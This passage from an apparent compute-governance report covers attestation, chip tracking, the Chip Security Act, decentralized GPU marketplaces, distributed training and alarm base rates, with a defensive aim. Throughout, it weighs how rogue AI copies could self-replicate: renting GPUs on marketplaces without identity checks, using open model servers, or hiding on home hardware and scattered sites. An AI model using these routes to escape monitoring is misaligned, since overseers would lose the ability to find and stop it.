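Attestation also doesn't show what an approved general-purpose program does later. If the image contains PyTorch, the measurement is the same whether the customer trains a model or runs one. The application that OpenAI's agents used on Modal's cloud would probably have passed attestation, since the agents didn't need to change its image.

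An attestation report is therefore more informative when the approved image can do less. If the image can serve only one model and the measurement includes the weights, a passing report shows which model the server loaded. The same method can't identify a stolen model among unknown ones, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. Most cloud customers would also reject a fixed image.

Account owners are better able to judge whether a workload is authorized. A company that knows its servers should run only five images can treat any other measurement as a sign of an intruder, without having to ask anyone about the job.

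Attestation covers only machines that send reports. If a data center has 1,000 GPUs and sends valid reports for 900, the regulator has to find out about the other 100 from sales records, a chip registry or an inspection.

### Confidential computing hides the tenant as well

Chip makers built these features largely to protect tenants. A hospital that rents GPUs wants proof that the provider's staff can't read its patient records, so it asks for an attestation report on the provider's machines. In oversight, the customer is the one who has to prove what is running, and the encryption that hides patient records from the provider can also hide a stolen model.

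With confidential computing, the provider can still count chip-hours, but it can no longer look inside the server when its records look suspicious. A provider could offer confidential computing only to customers who have passed full identity checks, but a thief using such a customer's account would get the same protection.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposed compromises in which a developer proves one limited fact and keeps the rest private. The fact might be that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, that it didn't use a forbidden dataset, or that a safety test gave a certain result. In a simple version, an approved measuring program would run beside the job in the protected environment and release only the answer. Attestation would show that this program was the approved one.

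A compute total is probably the easiest of these facts to prove, because it is a single number and reveals little about the model. Proving that a dataset was absent is harder, because a hash matches only an exact copy.

Other proposals would record the training itself. Shavit suggested in 2023 that a chip's firmware could regularly save hashes of a model's weights. The developer would later show its training records to inspectors, who would repeat parts of the run on a cluster both sides trust and check whether the weights matched. Shavit left a provably secure and efficient version to future work.

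Petrie and colleagues propose FlexHEG, an extra processor in a sealed case that would check all data passing into and out of the AI chip. It could count FLOP and record hashes of the training data, and would erase its secrets if someone opened the case. The designers are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Nobody has published how much the extra processor would slow the chip.

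Scale is another problem. Google Cloud now documents a format for attesting several GPUs together, along with the switches that connect them, but this is still far short of attesting a training run on 29,000 GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports, from older sources, that confidential computing on GPUs doesn't yet support jobs on several GPUs, but that seems out of date.

### Signed telemetry

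Signatures could also make sensor readings trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that their NVML classifier would need before a regulator could use it on a company's own hardware:

- A tamper-resistant way to read the sensors. Otherwise, an operator with control of the software can return false values.
- An authenticated channel from the GPU to the regulator. A key held in hardware signs the readings, and a nonce stops the operator from sending old readings from a permitted job.
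- Secure boot for the monitoring software. Attestation has to cover the program and the classifier, so that the operator can't install a version that labels everything as inference.

Even with all three protections, the signatures show only that the readings are genuine, and the classifier can still misclassify them, as it often did with disguised LoRA fine-tuning.

### Location checks

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a challenge. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer limits how far away the chip can be.

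Suppose a server in Singapore sends a nonce to a GPU that should be in Kuala Lumpur, and the signed answer arrives after 10 milliseconds:

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the GPU can't be there. If the answer takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 km, and the GPU could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur with a slow connection. A slow answer therefore doesn't show that the chip has moved, although a fast one rules out distant places.

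*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Brass and Aarne's estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method depends on the key staying in the chip, so that a faster answer from somewhere else would lack the right signature.

A chip's location is useful evidence when the chip isn't allowed to be there, as with smuggled hardware, but it is little help in detecting unauthorized workloads. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it remotely.

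### Expiring licences and networking limits

A chip could also need a signed licence to keep working at full speed. In one design, thousands of small circuits spread across the chip each count down a usage allowance and stop an essential function when it runs out. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors. Putting 10,000 of them on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, would take up:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

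*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers 40,000 transistors a tight budget once designers add defenses against tampering.

An H100 running at 40% of peak speed does about 10²¹ FLOP in 30 days, so a licence for that amount would last roughly a month. At each renewal, the regulator could ask what the chip had done. A smuggled chip would eventually lose its licence. In a version from the research organization RAND, the chip would then slow to 1% of its normal performance, and the 37-hour fine-tuning job from earlier would take about 154 days.

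This does not stop a thief from using a hijacked account. The data center is legitimate and renews its licences as usual, so the thief's job keeps running along with the other customers' jobs.

Networking limits would prevent large training runs by stopping chips from joining big clusters. One proposal from a US Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips and limit traffic outside it to 1 GB per second. At that speed, a full update for a model with 500 billion parameters would take about 17 minutes over a single link, far too long to repeat after every batch of data.

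However, the computers training INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. A full update is about 20 GB at two bytes per parameter, which would take about 20 seconds to send at the proposed limit. Nobody has worked out a limit that would stop frontier training and still allow ordinary scientific computing.

### What NVIDIA offers now

NVIDIA sells GPUs with confidential computing and provides the attestation tools described above. It also offers Fleet Intelligence, a newer, free monitoring service that became generally available in May 2026. The operator's servers run an open-source program that sends GPU readings to NVIDIA's cloud and does not change any settings. According to NVIDIA, the service also attests each GPU once a day or on demand and returns a pass or fail.

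Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On an H100, the program collects readings but doesn't attest the chip. NVIDIA says the chip signs the integrity measurements, but doesn't say it signs readings such as power and temperature. Fleet Intelligence therefore doesn't clearly meet Rahman and Tajdari's conditions, and a regulator that distrusts the operator still has reason to distrust the readings.

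Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, considered Fleet Intelligence unlikely to stop smuggling while it was voluntary, because operators could decline to join. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the service, so that they can show US officials which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that NVIDIA will also check customers' sites after delivery.

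NVIDIA gave no start date and didn't explain exactly how it would verify locations during an audit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes earlier NVIDIA software that estimated location from GPU readings and network delays. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has disclosed no enforcement procedures or penalties. The number of GPUs covered shows that such a system can run at scale, but not that it would catch an operator trying to deceive it.

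### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would turn some of this into law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026.

The House committee's text of the Chip Security Act requires a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad, and the Commerce Department would choose which kind. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that periodic inspections would count. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* likewise reports that the bill doesn't force companies to build in location tracking or remote shut-off. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes the bill more strictly, as requiring location verification.

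The department would have a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This favors inspections and software location checks over methods that need a new chip design. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator who knows the date can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, and the department could address it when it writes the rules.

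In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not comment. NVIDIA's announcement two weeks later makes Foster's account more believable.

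On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the annual defense bill. The current version requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill was not yet law, but Congress has passed the defense bill every year for half a century.

### What exists and what needs new chips

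*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means engineers could build the mechanism without fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. The table gives the ratings for the mechanisms discussed here.

| Mechanism | Rating | New chips needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | No |
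| Attestation with existing commercial hardware | Near-term | No, on chips that support it |
| Location checks in software | Near-term | No, on chips that support attestation |
| Proving facts about a workload to a regulator | Requires R&D | Probably, for strong protection against the owner |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires R&D | Existing counters could help, but they are easy to tamper with |
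| Expiring licences | Requires R&D | Yes, for designs built into the chip |
| Networking limits in the chip | Speculative | Yes |

Location checks have arguably moved up since April. The taxonomy cites an estimate that FLOP counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. A project that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

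The ratings also depend on who is trying to cheat. Researchers with physical access to the machines have broken some protected environments, and vendors generally reply that their products are not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable when the tenant trusts the data center's owner not to take the servers apart, but much less so when the owner is the suspect.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that imperfect protection can be enough. For companies and criminal groups, cheating only has to cost more than following the rules. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors could look for damage. Tampering during design or manufacture is a greater danger because it could affect every chip in a production run.

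### Chips already sold

Most older hardware can't support new security features, and rising rental prices for older GPUs suggest it will stay in use for some time. The Chip Security Act appears to cover chips that companies export or transfer after its requirement takes effect, so it would not cover chips already installed abroad unless they are transferred.

Software can help with some chips already in use. H100s have attestation hardware, although Fleet Intelligence doesn't use it, and Rahman and Tajdari cite a proposal to add expiring licences through firmware. But the owner has to install the update, and an owner with something to hide has good reason not to. Regulators would need to make the update a condition of something the owner wants, such as new chips or repairs. External power probes and inspections are more realistic for older data-center chips without attestation hardware. Consumer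 GPUs generally lack this hardware too.

### Who holds the keys

NVIDIA makes the chips, issues their certificates, publishes the approved values and runs the service that checks chips against them. A regulator can do this check itself, but it still depends on NVIDIA's values and has no independent way to confirm that approved firmware is harmless.

To address fears of a kill switch, Fleet Intelligence was designed so that it can't disable a GPU. That limits the potential for abuse, but if a data center needs a passing attestation report to get network access or a decryption key, whoever controls the approved values can still lock it out by withdrawing them.

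Expiring licences would concentrate power further, because the United States could slow down computers in another country by refusing to renew their licences, even if nobody there had broken a rule. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty. They suggest requiring the approval of all or most of a group of governments, but nobody has built such a system. Nuclear inspectors, a common model for these proposals, work with the consent of the countries they inspect and can't switch off a reactor from abroad.

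An oppressive government could also use a registry built to find smuggled chips to learn where its critics do their computing, and large AI companies might lobby for licence rules that small competitors and universities can't afford to meet. These risks are a good reason to prefer narrow reports, such as a chip's location or a compute total, and to keep the power to disable chips separate from the power to monitor them.

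## Decentralized marketplaces and privately owned GPUs

Most methods described so far rely on a provider that owns the machines and knows who rents them. On a decentralized compute marketplace, the hosts may be professional data centers or people with a spare gaming PC. With a privately owned GPU, there may be no provider.

### One rental from start to finish

Suppose a customer wants an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, and looks for one on the marketplace Vast.ai. The rental goes like this:

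1. Host registration. The card's owner verifies their identity, signs a hosting agreement, installs Vast.ai's software and sets a price, according to Vast.ai's *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*.
2. Testing. Vast.ai measures the machine's speed and reliability automatically.
3. Customer account. The customer verifies an email address and deposits at least $5, by credit card or in cryptocurrency.
4. Matching. The customer filters the listings by GPU, price and network speed, and picks a machine.
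5. Launch. The host's machine starts the customer's image in a container. The customer gets a command line and can run almost anything.
6. Billing. Vast.ai updates the balance every few seconds, and charges for GPU time, storage and every byte that enters or leaves. If the balance reaches zero, the job stops.
7. Deletion. When the customer deletes the rental, the customer's data disappears from the machine immediately, according to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*.

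After the deletion, Vast.ai should still know which account rented which machine, for how long, and how much data it moved, because it used those figures for billing. Its *Privacy Policy* (2025) also lets it keep some personal information after an account closes, compare users to find people with several accounts, and give records to law enforcement. An investigator who arrives a week late can probably learn something about the customer, but not what the customer ran.

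Akash, another marketplace, matches customers with hosts on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. According to Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle*, the customer posts a description of the computing it needs, hosts bid for the job, and the customer accepts a bid, then sends the chosen host a manifest specifying what to run. Outsiders can count the orders and leases on the ledger, which they can't do at a conventional cloud. But an account doesn't have to carry anyone's name, and one person can open many.

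### What the services ask of their customers

Clore.ai's *FAQ* describes a sign-up that requires only an email address and a password, and it lists only cryptocurrencies as payment methods. Akash customers need no account approval, according to *Akash Network Explained*, an article by Plisio, a cryptocurrency payment company that has an interest in making this sound attractive. Vast.ai requires hosts to verify their identity, but customers only have to verify an email address.

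Solidus AI Tech's *Compute Marketplace Terms and Conditions* are much stricter. Every customer has to complete a KYC check, or the equivalent for businesses, and the company can reject an account at its sole discretion. So a marketplace can require identity checks. Other operators leave them out because customers like fast sign-ups and no law clearly requires the checks for small rentals.

The models that the UK AI Security Institute tested in 2025 could rent machines but struggled with KYC, so a marketplace without KYC removes an obstacle for rogue copies. An agent with an email address and $5 in cryptocurrency could rent an A100 for a few hours, which is longer than the agents in Palisade Research's tests needed to make a copy.

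Marketplaces have rules against abuse. TensorDock's *Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, binds both customers and hosts, and covers user safety, privacy and intellectual property. Such a policy gives the company grounds to close an account, but only if someone notices the violation.

The supply of GPUs is small by the standards of frontier AI. In November 2024, Akash Network listed 645 GPUs from 73 active providers, with 427 of them in use. Even if all 645 had been H100s, the network would have had fewer than the 758 needed to exceed the US remote-access threshold. Index.vn's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally*, a secondary source, gives 61 active providers and 217 available GPUs in May 2026, almost the same number as were free in November 2024.

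*Q1 2026 Report* (Javed, 2026) puts total spending on Akash's computing since its launch at just over $5 million, about 2% of the $240 million needed to rent GPUs for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The same amount would rent two H100s to run Qwen3.5-122B-A10B for about 1,000 months. Vast.ai is probably larger, and claims more than 120,000 customers and hundreds of hosts. These figures also suggest that marketplaces are a minor concern for frontier training but a serious one for inference and fine-tuning.

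### Whom the technical checks protect

Vast.ai's "verified" label is based on a test of a machine's hardware, not an identity check. According to *Understanding Verification*, an automated system considers the machine's reliability, its hardware and network, its speed on typical AI tasks, and customer demand for that kind of machine. The system favors machines that are online at least 99.99% of the time. *Verification Stages* explains that a machine temporarily loses the label if the software detects an error. Customers can also use a filter, described in the *General FAQ*, to limit their search to data centers whose security certificates Vast.ai has confirmed.

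All of this protects customers from unreliable or dishonest hosts. It does nothing to protect the public from a dishonest customer.

Akash's checks have the same purpose. According to Akash Network's *Provider Service Overview*, a host's software decides whether to bid by comparing the order with the machine's attributes, its free resources and the host's pricing. These criteria don't include what the job is for. Akash Network's *Deploy with akt* requires each image to have a version tag or a hash so that the same job can run again later. A hash would help an investigator identify the exact image, but a customer can start from a common, harmless image and download any model afterwards.

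The host is in the best position to look inside a rental. A container shares the operating system of the machine it runs on, so the host can in principle list the customer's programs and read the GPU's sensors. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports a test confirming that a Vast.ai rental ran in a container, not on a virtual server or bare metal. However, Vast.ai is more likely to verify hosts that support virtual servers, which hide more from the host. It also assures customers that hosts have little incentive to access their data, since trust and verified status take time to build.

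Other marketplaces give hosts business records instead. QuickPod's *Overview* mentions contract history, occupancy and earnings. A host can learn from these that someone rented the card for 200 hours, but not what they used it for.

Customers have good reasons to want this. A clinic that analyzes patient records on a stranger's computer has more to fear from the host than it would from Amazon. But a host has little reason to investigate a job that earns it money.

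Intermediaries can further separate the host from the person using the model. Akash also sells access to ready-made models, and Javed reports that this service handled 1.7 billion tokens a day through OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many model hosts. Akash's founder, Greg Osuri, has said some users don't realize they are on the network.

### What a gaming card can run

Qwen3.6-27B, one of the models that copied itself in Palisade's tests, has 27 billion parameters. At half a byte each, the weights take:

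27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB

One RTX 4090 can hold the model's weights and still have 10.5 GB left for working memory. The card reads about 1,000 GB per second from its memory and has to read all the weights for each token, so it can produce at most about 74 tokens per second for a single request. At that rate, it would produce more than 6 million tokens a day, compared with 34,000 for the 15 Android TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's test.

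Larger open-weight models need several cards:

| Model | Weights at half a byte per parameter | 24 GB cards needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 61 GB | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 372 GB | 16 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was a year old by December 2026. A hobbyist with 16 GPUs could therefore run a model close to OpenAI's best from a year earlier, though shrinking the weights would lose some accuracy. Most people with a gaming PC have one GPU and can run only much weaker models.

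The gap can be smaller on a particular task. In Palisade's replication test, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded as often as GPT-5.4, though far less often than Claude Opus 4.6. Palisade ran the Qwen model on an 80 GB A100, which has room for more precise weights than a gaming card does, so the version that fits on a gaming card might do worse.

Gaming cards can also fine-tune large models. Vast.ai's *GPU Cloud Computing Resources* (2025) lists a guide to fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on two RTX 4090s, using LoRA with the original weights stored at about half a byte each, or 35 GB in total. At 40% of their peak speed of about 165 TFLOP/s each, two RTX 4090s would need 37 days for the fine-tuning job that takes eight H100s 37 hours.

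### Who could see a private GPU at work

Suppose one RTX 4090 in a house runs Qwen3.6-27B day and night. Very little evidence leaves the building.

| Observer | What it can see | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The machine's owner | Heat, fan noise, GPU load and the electricity bill | None, if nobody in the house started the job |
| The internet provider | A 13.5 GB download, then about 300 bytes of text per second | A video game, then almost any online service |
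| The power company | Up to 450 watts, or 324 kWh a month | An electric car |
| The website that supplied the weights | The internet address that downloaded them | Ordinary use of a public model |

The download would take about six minutes on an average American connection. Nearly all internet traffic is encrypted, so the internet provider could see the transfer's size and destination but not its contents. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses infrared imaging that can find undeclared data centers by their heat, but a single gaming PC produces less heat than an electric heater. According to the same paper, cloud providers' records don't cover privately owned machines, and suspending a cloud account has no effect on them.

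The owner of a PC has by far the best chance of noticing that a thief has hijacked it, but if the owner is the one breaking a rule and the weights arrived on a disk, probably nobody else will notice.

### Model servers left open to the internet

A private model is much easier to find if its owner has left it open to outsiders. A model server is a program that receives prompts over a network. People often want to use their model from a phone or another computer, and if they open the server to the internet without a password, anyone who finds the address can use it too. A researcher can find such servers by sending a harmless request to many addresses and checking which ones respond like a model server.

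Criminals also look for open servers, as the agent that Symantec caught was doing. An open server is even more convenient for an agent than a marketplace, because the agent can get inference without an account, a payment or its own copy of the weights.

A scan can count open servers, but it can't show whether strangers are using them or whether the owners meant to share them. An owner can check the server's log for requests that nobody in the household made. Volunteers who scan for open servers could warn the owners, and this would intrude very little on privacy if the volunteers only check whether a server is open and never read stored prompts.

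### Why training can work over ordinary internet links

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organization coordinates machines at several sites, while in decentralized training, a community contributes the machines and nobody is in charge. Both need training methods that require less communication between machines.

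In ordinary parallel training, each site trains its own copy of the model and exchanges updates with the others after every step. For a model with 72.7 billion parameters at two bytes each, an update is about 145 GB. Sending it over a 100 Mbps home connection takes more than three hours, and the GPUs sit idle during that time.

DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges:

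1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy for a number of steps, such as 19, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the starting point.
4. It compresses this change and sends it.
5. The sites average the changes, apply the result to the shared weights and begin again.

Compressing the change 150-fold shrinks it to about 1 GB, which takes 78 seconds to send. The sites also send it only once every 19 steps, so total communication falls by a factor of 2,850. In a later version, the GPUs keep training during the transfer.

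However, the copies diverge between exchanges, and the average of many different copies can be worse than the individual copies. Each site also has to hold the whole model in memory, unless several sites share one copy, which requires far more communication.

In mid-2025, the largest models that startups had trained this way from scratch had about 10 billion parameters and did worse on benchmarks than other models of similar size. The startups had raised around $145 million, and one of them hoped to match OpenAI's o3 by the end of that year. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published run since then. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Its GPUs spent 94.5% of the time computing, so the slow connections caused very little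 delay.

Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B, a 2023 Meta model far less capable than o3. Training Covenant-72B used about 0.5% of 10²⁶ FLOP. That much compute would take about 340,000 GPU-hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed and cost $1.1 million.

Hosts that disappear or respond slowly are another problem for decentralized training. Toth and Oprisa (2026) simulated this with a very small model in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, a paper from the startup Spheroid Labs about its own system. The model's error was almost the same when 86% of updates arrived in time (1.913) as when all of them did (1.910), but it rose to 2.290 when 22% did. The simulation ran on one GPU, so it is only a rough guide to a network of home computers.

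### How large a hidden run could be

Rahman wanted to know whether a well-funded developer could train a large model on sites so small that no proposed rule would require registering them. His simulator gives each site a 100 Mbps connection and at most the computing speed of 16 H100s. The developer buys the hardware and has up to 740 days. The table gives the cheapest configuration for several targets.

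| Compute after losses from distribution | Hardware | Cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 sites with 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 sites with 16 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 sites with 50 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 sites with 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

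The last column is lower for the big runs because the memory at each site limits the model's size, so the developer has to train a small model on far more data than is efficient.

Rahman concludes that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold and produce models as capable as the current frontier. The table supports the claim about thresholds better than the claim about capability. The $3.8 billion run produces a model that an efficient data center could match with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the estimate for GPT-4 in 2023. Better training methods would make the new model stronger than GPT-4, but that is not enough to put it at the frontier. Rahman says his adjustment is too harsh on models trained with somewhat more data than is efficient, but this run uses 51 times the efficient ratio.

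It would also be extremely wasteful. Running the 4,706 sites' roughly 75,000 H100s for the full 740 days would use 1.3 billion GPU-hours, 19 times as many as the same run in a single cluster. For the 10²⁵ target, the distributed run would use only about three times as many GPU-hours as a single cluster.

Rahman's two-year limit assumes that an international agreement has greatly slowed progress in chips and software. A very long training run makes sense only if nobody can overtake it by starting later with better technology. He calculates that this limits a run to about four and a half months at today's rate of progress, and to 740 days with the slowdown. He argues that six months would still be long enough to exceed the thresholds, but the two sites in the table's first row would reach only about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in that time. To exceed the thresholds, the developer would need three or four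 times as many GPUs, which many companies could still afford.

The simulator's largest estimates are the least certain. Rahman based its main efficiency factors on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but some of his scenarios have 250 times as many copies. He acknowledges this, and considers the finding about thresholds robust but the exact figures above 10²⁶ FLOP very uncertain. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of words of fresh training data and that no site falls behind.

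*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) made no such estimate and treated the ultimate scale of low-communication training as an open question. It expected the biggest AI companies to stay ahead because they could adopt any useful method themselves. It also argued that export controls would remain useful, because the new methods change where the chips can be but don't reduce how many a developer needs. Rahman's results are compatible with most of this, since in his model hiding a frontier run takes billions of dollars' worth of chips. He differs mainly on how urgently regulators need to act on smaller runs.

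The first row is the most worrying for a regulator, because someone could spend about $1.9 million to rent 32 H100s for 740 days. A total of 10²⁴ FLOP breaks no current law, but it would exceed the limit in the agreement Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025.

None of this shows that gaming PCs could train such models together. Rahman's sites cost around $800,000 each and belong to one organization. In his simulator, 1,280 GB of memory is enough to train a model with 91 billion parameters, or about 14 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a card with 24 GB could train a model with about 1.7 billion parameters.

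### Running a model needs much less

A rogue copy does not need to train anything, so even effective limits on training do not affect it. It can run on one gaming card or two H100s, and a slow internet connection can carry its text.

A model depends on the connections between hosts only if it is too large for one host. Each host then holds some of the model's layers, and every token passes through all the hosts in turn. If 16 home computers share GLM-5.2 and each transfer takes 50 milliseconds, each token takes at least 0.8 seconds. The network could process several requests at once, but each answer would arrive slowly.

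Toth and Oprisa avoid much of this delay by producing a whole passage each time the data passes through the hosts. To test size and speed, they ran a structure the size of a 75.8-billion-parameter model over the public internet on three hosts with data-center GPUs, but they did not use a trained model of that size. Their method requires special training, so nobody can simply apply it to GLM-5.2. The test is therefore weak evidence that a large rogue model could soon run on scattered home computers.

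If that did become practical, finding one host would not be enough to stop the model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* describes networks that reorganize themselves when a GPU drops out and accept replacements without anyone's approval. No training network was fully decentralized in mid-2025, but several startups aimed to build one.

### What could close the gap

It would be best to start with marketplace operators, because they already hold the account and billing records. A regulator could require them to check customers' identities as carefully as hosts', and to keep rental records for a fixed period. This would make it harder for an agent without a real person's documents to rent GPUs. It would also exclude some dissidents and people from countries whose documents the operator doesn't accept. As with conventional clouds, a lighter check for small rentals would exclude fewer of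 these people, but most rogue copies would face only that check.

Akash is a harder case because customers post their orders to a ledger and no single company has to approve them. The duty would probably have to fall on the providers that host the workloads. A regulator could oversee Akash's 61 active providers, but not if most of them are abroad.

Operators could also refuse payments that they can't trace to a person. Someone with a stolen credit card would still pass this check, while honest customers without a bank card would lose access. People also have legitimate reasons to keep their purchases private. Payment checks make more sense for large deposits than for $5 ones.

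Host-side monitoring is technically easy, since a marketplace's software already runs on every machine. That software could include a classifier like the one Rahman and Tajdari tested, partly on consumer GPUs, but the classifier would miss a rogue copy that only runs inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classification becomes less accurate when a training job is spread across providers. Customers would reasonably object to any monitoring that lets a stranger see more of their work. Recording only GPU-hours and traffic volume, which the operator needs for billing anyway, is easier to defend.

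For large distributed training runs, Rahman rates several measures by their effect on companies and other non-state groups, their effect on governments, and the burden on everyone else:

| Measure | Against non-state groups | Against governments | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registration above a memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
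| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |

He recommends the first four. Monitoring by internet providers fails because each site can train with less than 40 Mbps of traffic, below the average upload speed of an American household, and can vary its traffic pattern. Limits on internet speed would penalize all users to stop a few.

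A chip registry works well against distributed training because training this way takes more chips than training in one data center. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023, so a registry could record the chips where they are made. Older chips would remain outside it, and developers can now combine different kinds of chips in one run. Extending the registry to gaming cards would put millions of households on a government list, a large intrusion for little benefit, since those cards contribute hardly anything to frontier training.

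Size thresholds avoid most of this intrusion. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement would require registration of any cluster faster than 16 H100s. Fifty A100s are just below that speed but have 4,000 GB of memory, enough to train a much larger model than 16 H100s could. Rahman therefore proposes a second limit of 1,280 GB of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. He estimates that this would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50% and require roughly five times as many sites for the same quality. Ordinary workstations and single servers with eight GPUs would be exempt, but a university department with 17 H100s would have to register.

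The thresholds also exempt rogue copies. GLM-5.2 stored at one byte per parameter fits on 16 H100s, which is the limit, and smaller models need far fewer.

Whistleblowers would be most useful against operations with many sites, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the machines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. According to Rahman, the Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. A rogue AI copy has no staff who could report it, but a person who helped it rent machines might.

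The most sensible policy at present is to leave alone people who run models on their own computers. To detect a rogue copy on a home PC, a government would need monitoring software in private homes, and almost everyone it watched would be doing something legal. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* also describes benefits of spreading AI more widely, such as reducing the power of a few large companies and letting models learn from private data without collecting it in one place. It suggests that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized AI stays well behind the frontier and defenses improve.

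Under this policy, some unauthorized models will run undetected on private hardware. That is tolerable as long as the models that fit on one or two gaming GPUs remain much weaker than the best ones. If a model that small could reliably break into well-defended systems, the case for leaving small users alone would be weaker, but monitoring their computers would be no easier.

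## Deciding what to do with an alarm

Most alarms will be false, because unauthorized workloads are rare and detectors sometimes flag authorized ones. Before a provider cuts off a customer, it needs to know how likely the alarm is to be true and how much harm a mistake would do.

### How many alarms are true

Suppose a provider rents out GPUs for inference only, and one job in 10,000 is secretly training a model. The provider uses a classifier with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured on GPU sensor readings, so it flags 98.9% of training and 3.06% of everything else. In a million jobs, 100 are secretly training, and the classifier flags about 99 of them. It also flags about 30,600 of the other 999,900:

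99 ÷ (99 + 30,600) = 0.32%

The provider gets roughly 310 false alarms for each true one.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this problem for software that detects computer intrusions and argues that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor. The same is true here, since detecting every unauthorized workload would raise the share of true alarms only from 0.32% to 0.33%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would make about half the alarms true.

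The calculation applies an error rate for 30-second windows to whole jobs, but the classifier makes a separate decision for each of the roughly 240 overlapping windows in a one-hour job. If the errors were random and the provider flagged a job whenever a single window looked like training, more than 99.9% of harmless one-hour jobs would set off an alarm. Requiring most of the windows to look like training would avoid these false alarms, except for harmless programs that resemble training throughout.

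A low alarm rate on one GPU can also become unmanageable across a data center. The signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one GPU. At that rate, 1,000 GPUs would produce:

1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8 = 2,727 false alarms a day

If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the provider needs 57 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

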